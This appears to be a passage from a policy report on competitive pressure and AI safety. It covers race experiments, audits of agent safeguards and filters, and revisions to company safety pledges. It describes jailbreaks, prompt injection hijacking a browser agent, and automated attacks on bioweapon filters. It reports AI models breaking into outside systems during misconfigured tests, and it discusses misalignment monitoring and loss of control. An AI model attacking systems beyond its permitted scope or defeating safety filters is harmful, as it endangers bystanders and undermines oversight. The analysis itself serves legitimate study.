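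The most convincing of them concerns the rival's behaviour. In regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607, which multiplies the odds by

e^0.607 ≈ 1.8

A player who had just chosen Safe, and would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe next, would therefore choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time. This estimate has a p-value of 0.002, which remains significant after a correction for 20 tests. It also fits many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people tend to copy their partner's last move.

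The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline. In this regression, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the result just misses significance. The baseline may absorb some of the copying between partners, so this figure could be too low.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title comes from it. Only one of the four main regressions that include race position shows leaders choosing Unsafe significantly less often (p = 0.048), and that estimate applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. In the two simplest of the four, leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly. Part of the problem is that players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders were inclined to choose it anyway.

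If players who were behind did take more risks, fear of losing may not be the reason. A player well behind earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe, and risked nothing unless they caught up. Real companies lack that protection, since the firm in second place can also cause a disaster and end up in court.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. When earnings strongly affect what spreads, the model predicts almost no Unsafe choices under the 90 percent cap, where real participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to reduce the strength of that effect to a 200th of its reference value and allow more random switching between strategies. They also chose the model's four strategies after seeing how people played, so the fit adds little independent support.

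### Earlier contests

Economists studied risk-taking by people who are behind long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010), two players chose between a safe and a risky strategy, and those who started behind tended to take more risk. The choice also depended on whether the two players' gambles were likely to succeed together. When gambles are linked in this way, a leader can protect the lead by copying the rival's gamble.

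Finance professionals react to rank even when no money depends on it. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested 657 professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when a prize went to the best performer and also when they only saw a ranking, while students who were doing badly took more risk only when there was a prize.

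In *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (2020), the same researchers then studied how people invest when someone else's money is at stake. They randomly gave 805 American finance professionals a place in a ranking of six. Each then chose between a certain $2.25 and a gamble with the same average payoff, which offered a 75 percent chance of winning $9 and a 25 percent chance of losing $18. Some invested for themselves, and others for real clients who had agreed to cover any losses themselves.

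| Who gained or lost | Top half choosing the gamble | Bottom half choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| The professional alone | 50% | 62% |
| Client and professional equally | 50% | 60% |
| Client and professional equally, with a reminder about the client | 56% | 64% |
| The client alone, with a reminder and a fixed fee for the professional | 61% | 60% |

A computer assigned the ranks in this experiment, so it gives better evidence about the effect of being behind than the AI race experiment, where players' own choices determined their position. A low rank made professionals more willing to gamble, and they were about as willing to gamble with a client's money as with their own. The difference between low and high ranks disappeared when professionals received a fixed fee, though the statistical evidence that the fee caused this is weak. They still took risks under the fixed fee, and even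 those at the top of the ranking gambled about 60 percent of the time.

Results from other contests are more mixed. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reported an experiment on patent races in which players put in the most effort when they were level. Outside the laboratory, *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined contests between professional teams and found no support for the prediction that teams take more risk when they are behind.

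#### What happens without a rival

None of these results shows how much risk people would take with nobody to beat. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) tested this with 240 students. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one, four times a second, until they chose to stop. In the middle version of the task, each move had a 47 percent chance of going up, so waiting lowered the number on average. In the contest, the student who stopped at the higher number won a prize. In the solo version, the number at which a student stopped set their own chance of winning, so they did best by stopping at once.

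Students let the number run 82 percent of the time in the contest and 79 percent of the time on their own. If the researchers had run only the contest, they could easily have attributed the gambling to competition, even though students gambled almost as often without it.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, every participant raced against an opponent, and only the cap varied. Without a solo version for comparison, the experiment cannot measure the effect of competition, so the 56 percent rate of Unsafe choices is not evidence that competition makes people reckless. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe just because it paid more in each round.

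The best estimate of how competition affects behaviour comes from a much larger project on a related question. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment with competitive and non-competitive conditions, then ran all the experiments on a total of 18,123 people. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity. On average, competition made behaviour worse by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

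The true effect also varied from one experimental design to another, by about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment, including one on an AI race, is therefore a poor guide to what competition does in general.

### From volunteers to companies and ministries

The prize in the AI race was only £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of their fixed fee. People may take more risks with £2 than an executive would with a company, or they may care less about winning, so it is hard to tell which way the small stakes bias the results.

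A bigger limitation for Sawyer's argument is that the risk fell entirely on the person who chose it. An Unsafe choice could reduce a rival's earnings, but it could not hurt a bystander. Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, but they would not necessarily choose it even more often if strangers bore the risk. Some earlier studies reviewed by Kirchler and colleagues found that people take more risk on behalf of others, and some found that they take less.

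The race also left out most of what brought safeguards into cars and nuclear plants: regulators, insurers, injured people who could sue, and customers who might prefer a safer product. The players could not talk to each other or sign an agreement. A company's decision to skip a safety test may pass through engineers, lawyers and a board over several months, and any of them might stop it, although they might also all want to win.

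Using ordinary volunteers could understate the problem. In a survey, Kirchler and colleagues found that finance professionals cared more about outperforming others than the general public did, and nearly as much as professional athletes. If AI companies attract similarly competitive people, their leaders may react more strongly to a rival than Prolific users do. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was running an AI company.

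The results are even weaker evidence of how defence ministries would act, because a game played for £2 cannot reproduce a decision in which officials weigh a rival state's weapons and the lives of their own citizens.

The finding most likely to apply outside the experiment is that people respond to what their rival has just done. This fits the economic models in which two firms can restrain each other if each sees the other holding back. But participants saw every choice their rival made, while an AI company can keep a skipped test secret for months.

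The Future of Life Institute helped fund the research. Teesside University's project description, *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, includes plans to test penalties for unsafe choices, rewards for safe ones, and safety agreements between players. The 2026 experiment tested none of these. An experiment would come much closer to Sawyer's question if a winner's setback also took money from a bystander, and if the race were run once without a penalty and once with the winner paying compensation.

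## What audits find in commercial AI products

Players in the AI race experiment had only two options, Safe and Unsafe. Companies that sell real AI systems choose among many separate protections, and can include those their customers like while leaving out others. Two public audits from 2026 compare these choices, though both depend heavily on what the companies publish.

### The types of software safeguard

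The most basic protection is in the model itself. After a language model learns from text, its maker trains it further to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. The refusal is a learned tendency, not a fixed rule, so users can sometimes get around it with unusual wording, called a jailbreak.

Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it. A jailbreak that works on the model may fail against the filter, and the maker can update the filter without retraining the model.

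AI agents need more safeguards because they take actions as well as generate text. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting the user's other files or reaching the internet. An approval step requires a person to agree before the agent spends money or deletes a file. An emergency stop lets the user halt a task in progress. A maker can also limit a dangerous model to chosen customers.

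Customers can remove some of these protections, and more of them if the maker lets them download the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

| Safeguard | If the maker runs the model | If the customer downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Stays, though jailbreaks may defeat it | The customer can train it away |
| Filters | Stay, if the maker applies them to everyone | The customer can leave them out |
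| Sandbox | Often optional | The customer decides |
| Approval steps | Users can often turn them off | The customer decides |
| Emergency stop | Usually stays, but somebody has to use it | The customer decides |
| Restricted release | Stays | Ends once the weights are public |

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but a user can switch on a mode that approves actions automatically. The user also has to turn on its sandbox for commands. These protections are useful but not fundamental, because an ordinary user controls them. The model's training and Anthropic's filters are closer to fundamental safeguards, because the user can't switch them off.

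With business software, the customer also chooses which safeguards to use. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI sell companies tools for building their own agents, generally with guardrails as optional modules. Employees may be unable to turn off a guardrail that their company has turned on, and the people who deal with the agent have no say if the company leaves one off.

A company that releases a model's weights for download cannot recall the copies, so it cannot correct a weakness in them or cut off someone who misuses them. Outside researchers can inspect such models more freely, which is valuable for safety. But no software protection is fundamental once a customer has the weights and the skill to alter them.

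### Thirty AI agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) surveys 30 widely used agents. The researchers began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that the public could use without programming skills. Twelve were chat products such as ChatGPT, five mainly operated a web browser or a device, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks.

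The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all, using public documents, demonstrations and corrections from developers. They gave the companies four weeks to respond. Just under a quarter did, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers tried some of the products' interfaces but did not test how any agent behaved.

Eight of the fields concerned safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56 percent. The share of missing entries was highest for business platforms, at 66 percent, and lowest for chat products, at 44 percent. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight fields. Two Chinese-developed agents, from Moonshot AI and Manus, had public information in only one.

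That headline figure measures what makers disclose more than how well their products are protected. Only two of the eight fields, guardrails and sandboxing, describe safeguards in the product. The others cover which risks the maker assessed, its own safety tests, outside tests, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. An empty entry for incidents might mean that there are no known incidents.

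The counts for individual items are more useful, and the table shows how many of the 30 products had public documentation of each. The figures for emergency stops and compliance standards come from other parts of the survey.

| What the researchers looked for | Products with documentation |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard | 25 |
| Guardrails, including optional ones | 21 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
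| A scheme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of the maker's own safety tests | 5 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

Four products that run on their own had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw an individual agent from use.

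The researchers considered 13 of the products to have frontier levels of autonomy. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of these had published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers often publish tests of the underlying model instead, but an agent also has tools, memory and permissions that can create new dangers. Staufer made the same point in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, adding that very few developers share evaluations of how the agent itself behaves.

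#### What business customers ask for

The compliance standards were mostly security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which assure business customers that a supplier has sound procedures for protecting data. A company can earn one without anyone checking whether its agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

Twenty-five products had such standards and three had documented outside safety testing. HubSpot paid outsiders to try to break into Breeze, but published neither their methods nor their results. The gap between these counts is roughly what the economic models predict, since a data leak hurts the customer, who can refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier. But auditors have also issued the certificates for years using established checklists, while few people had any experience of testing AI agents in 2025. The gap is therefore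 consistent with the explanation based on incentives but doesn't prove it.

How agents treat other people's websites is a clearer test, because website owners neither make nor buy the agents. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. Six used technical identifiers that made their traffic look like an ordinary person's browser, and Browser Use advertised that its agent browses "like a human". Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify their origin. Several developers had thus not only omitted a protection for outsiders but also built features that made outsiders' own defences less effective. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that an agent fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant and need not follow rules written for automated crawlers.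 Amazon disagreed and sued. The harm here is mostly commercial, however, so it is weaker evidence of how companies would treat a risk to someone's life.

Safeguards also differed a great deal between products in the same market, so competition did not force every company down to the same level of protection. ChatGPT Agent worked on a remote virtual computer with limited network access and asked the user before sensitive steps such as paying. Comet did not ask once a user had given it a task, and the researchers found no documented sandbox, agent-specific safety tests or outside testing for it. Security researchers had already shown that instructions hidden in web pages could hijack Comet.

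The smallest counts depend on the researchers' judgment. The entry for Claude Code cites an outside company's test of its resistance to attacks, yet the researchers did not include it among the three products they counted as having outside testing. The survey also describes products as of 31 December 2025, and most have surely changed since.

### Grading nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies rather than individual products, using 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

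| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
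| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The three leading companies got their best grades for sharing information, which takes fewer resources than solving a hard technical problem.

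The "current harms" domain comes closest to Sawyer's question about what is inside the machine. It includes scores on safety benchmarks, watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated content, and protections that stop customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. It also includes the companies' military work, so even this grade doesn't measure the product alone. xAI failed partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. Bengio and colleagues had given such images as an example of external harm.

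Reviewers also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models covered by the Index. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, usually by comparing volunteers who have access to it with volunteers who don't. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used its model broadly for a period before outside testing ended.

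#### How much weight the grades can bear

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation, and two of its 37 indicators, both in the information-sharing domain, reward cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, calling for a ban on superintelligence. The panel includes distinguished computer scientists, but also founders of organisations that campaign on AI.

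None of this makes the grades wrong, and a sceptical reader can check much of the evidence because the institute published what it gave reviewers. But it kept each reviewer's grades confidential and let reviewers weigh the indicators as they chose, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C reflects seven similar opinions or sharp disagreement. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that benchmarks miss many real harms.

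Grades for Chinese companies may miss safeguards that the law requires. Chinese law requires providers of public AI services to file information with the government and assess security before release, and national standards specify how to do the assessment. A company may therefore have built in a required filter without publishing a voluntary safety framework. The institute gave reviewers a summary of these rules, but it still graded mostly on what companies disclose.

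The gap between the highest and lowest grades is too wide for these problems to explain fully. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest overall grades and also had some of the most capable models. That is hard to reconcile with a simple theory in which safety always makes a company fall behind its competitors. It fits better with Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' finding that firms with more resources may spend some of them on safety, although nine companies are far too few to establish a cause.

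### Safeguards that companies have built

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is strong evidence against the broad claim that businesses won't restrain a dangerous product. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic did not sell it to the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI judged in June that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

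Anthropic presumably gave up some sales, and the restriction mainly benefited people whose computers attackers might otherwise have broken into. The company also gained publicity and goodwill, and avoided blame for any attacks that might have followed. The restriction was fairly brief, as Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public in June. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access on national security grounds, and access returned on 1 July.

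The rerouting on Fable 5 passes the hard test for a safeguard because customers with innocent security questions may get poorer answers so that criminals get less help.

#### How well filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports how an earlier set of Anthropic's filters performed against 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks on a version of Claude. The filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7 percent. Sawyer's prediction does not fit a company that pays nearly a quarter more to run its model, largely to protect the public from weapons.

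A filter that stops more than 95 percent of attempts can still let a patient attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.956^20 ≈ 59%

Real attempts to bypass a filter are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. This is why filters need other safeguards to back them up. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists real-time filters alongside later review of conversations, access controls, and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

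Newer results suggest that attacking filters is getting easier to automate. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack three generations of its biological-weapons filters using eight test questions. It then built an automated attacker and compared the two on all 24 combinations of question and filter. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the human contests had taken weeks or months. The comparison shows that the company was looking for weaknesses in its own filters, and that someone with similar tools could probably find them too. It doesn't measure the share of attacks that the filters stop.

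#### Safeguards that were switched off

Anthropic had working filters for biological weapons but left them off for some users. They stayed off for those users for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Before then, a survey of public documents would have correctly recorded that Anthropic had such filters, but not that some users' chats ran without them.

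Sandboxes also failed in four cases covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, harming people who had no part in the tests. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the tests were misconfigured. They also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released versions, which is normal for tests of a model's full ability.

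Anthropic had records of these break-ins long before anyone there noticed them. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out that one incident in April went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic did not find another incident, from January, until August. Its first search had missed the relevant records, and staff came across them while collecting material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

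### Low risk without strong safeguards

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's judgment of how dangerous Anthropic's models were as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, and METR's best guess was that this was correct. METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented one.

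The distinction matters for Sawyer's argument. ELIZA did no serious damage either, and nobody would attribute that to safeguards. If a system is safe because its abilities are limited, it becomes less safe as they improve. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore poor evidence that companies have built adequate protections.

The reviewers called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions. Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

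### The disclosure gap

Unpublished information can count against a company, as METR's finding shows, but it can also count in the company's favour. Staufer and colleagues marked a field "None" when they had confirmed that a product lacked something and "None found" when they had looked but found no evidence of it. They found documented sandboxes for nine of the 30 products, so if those documents are accurate, the true number could be anywhere from nine to 30.

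A company's silence about its safeguards is still some evidence that they are weak, because a company with impressive safeguards can usually gain by advertising them. Economists have long used this argument to explain why sellers reveal good news without being forced to. It works only if customers care about the information and can check it, and if publishing it has few drawbacks for the company. Those conditions hold for security certificates, but much less well for protections that benefit people other than the customer, or for details of a filter that would help an attacker defeat it.

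Competition also makes companies secretive. METR had extensive access to private data when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. In a companion review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, a disagreement that Anthropic's public report alone would not have settled.

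#### An audit that could close it

A better audit would start by testing the products people use. Testers could press the stop button in the middle of a task, try to turn off the approval steps, and plant a harmful instruction on a web page for the agent to read. They could do most of this without the maker's permission if they used their own accounts and websites. Running the same tests on all 30 agents would replace many of the "None found" entries with results and give buyers ratings to compare, much like crash ratings for cars.

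Outside testing cannot reveal that a filter is off for one group of users. To find that, auditors need the company's records of which protections were running, on what share of traffic, and for how long. They should choose the records themselves, since a company that searches its own files may miss incidents, as Anthropic did. They also need to test the sandbox and filters under the settings the company actually uses, and retest after each major update.

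Companies have begun to allow access of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR ran inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those months. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, and Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for the work.

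Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies, its team is small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last objection seems the most serious. By contrast, a government regulator backed the nuclear operators' private inspectors. Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of AI companies and would at least make it harder for a company to end an audit it dislikes.

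Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have no agreed standard to check against because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop one. The lack of a standard is a good reason to doubt any certificate that a model is safe overall, but it is much less of an obstacle to checking particular safeguards. For example, auditors can use a company's logs to check whether a filter was running on a given day.

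Even a thorough test would not show whether a company was unwilling to protect people or unable to. Auditors would also need records of which safeguards its staff proposed, what they expected each one to cost, and who rejected them, and companies rarely volunteer such records.

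## Company pledges, lawsuits and insider testimony

Outsiders rarely learn who inside an AI company rejected a safeguard, or why, but they can compare the company's earlier promises with its later ones. Several developers once included a pause commitment in their safety frameworks, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model that reached a stated danger level without adequate protection. A company has the most to lose by keeping such a promise when a rival is close behind, so changes to the wording may indicate commercial pressure.

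### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed language that had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

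The old commitment had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went much further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that many people still thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

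In 2026 Anthropic lowered the level of safeguards it promises by default. Previously it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did without. It now promises stronger safeguards only if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could, for example, replace all of the company's own researchers.

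| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
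| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is roughly level with a rival whose safeguards are weak. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the table does not cover.

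Anthropic's new policy also shifts the burden of proof. The old policy kept strong safeguards in place if Anthropic could not tell how careful its rivals were. Now the company must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, and AI companies keep much of that evidence private.

If every company adopted only the second promise, two outcomes would be stable. Either all of them would be careful because the others were, or none would be. This resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A conditional promise can therefore do some good, but it does not get any company to be careful before the others are.

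#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

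These statements are direct evidence that competition changed a safety promise. Competition may not be the whole explanation, since blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that a pause would cost too much revenue.

Anthropic's argument depends on it being more careful than whoever would overtake it. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone still reduced the chance of catastrophe. The model doesn't include any added benefit from having the most careful lab in the lead, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, but it is a reason to doubt that a lone pause would be useless or harmful. Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, and add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

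Anthropic also had reasons that had little to do with rivals. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but that these results did not show that the risk was high either. It also quoted the research institute RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that drops a promise for that reason is unable to keep it rather than unwilling. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it could then avoid expensive safeguards.

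The policy produced real protection while it was in force. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop filters for chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 the company activated the safeguards that include them. The 2026 revision kept those safeguards but weakened a promise about future protections. Even while Anthropic was still promising biological-weapons filters, it left them off for some users.

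People who follow the company disagree about how much the change matters. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and now expected it to do little that would interfere with business. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, partly because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise nobody will follow. But Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels" of capability, so it withdrew the pause commitment before keeping it would have been most expensive.

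### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, stated that the company would not develop a model further if it still posed a critical risk after safeguards. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while OpenAI develops such a model. Under a new clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

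The third condition is weaker than it sounds because once one company has released a dangerous model, a second similar model may add only a little to the total risk, and a third even less. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own adjustment made little difference, even though the first and least careful company had lowered the standard for all of them. The requirement to stay more protective than a rival limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but if the rival's safeguards are weak, OpenAI's could be nearly as weak. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

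Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, if a model approached a danger level before protections were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Much like Anthropic, it reasoned that one company's precautions have much less value to society if the rest of the field does not take them.

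Meta's revision is harder to classify. In an earlier framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and nothing could reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, omits those words from the matching sentence and refers to a table of measures. But the new framework still makes safeguards a condition, since Meta writes that it would develop or deploy a dangerous model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated".

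Meta tightened another part of the test. The old threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could fall outside it if a rival's product already offered the same dangerous help. The new threshold applies to a model that would "substantially contribute" to one, regardless of what else is on the market. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the new version as more rigorous, which is accurate for this part of the test.

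| Company | Earlier promise | Later promise | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | To delay in two defined situations | Yes, much more than before |
| OpenAI | Not to develop further a model that remains a critical risk | To have sufficient safeguards during development | Yes, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | To put work on hold or take other steps | To apply its measures, perhaps only if others do | Yes |
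| Meta | To stop development if the risk cannot be reduced | To proceed once safeguards are validated | Less than before |

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that all four companies had weakened or eliminated their pause commitments, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The wording of Anthropic's commitment supports this conclusion, but their conclusion about Meta leaves out the company's broader threshold.

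### A pause by one company

OpenAI slowed its model development in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also stopped research models from running code or using internet tools until it could check each type of work.

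OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI's two-week pause is good evidence that a company can pause alone despite competition. OpenAI's framework probably helped, because the company had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical threshold for hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that it did. But the pause was short and came after the models had already attacked somebody else. OpenAI also had its own reasons to act, since the same models had compromised parts of its research systems.

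OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Like Anthropic, it was revising its rules just as its models approached the thresholds in them. The changes OpenAI described in August were stricter, so companies do not always weaken their rules when they revise them at that point.

### An appeal and an accord

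On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 signed it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They mainly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

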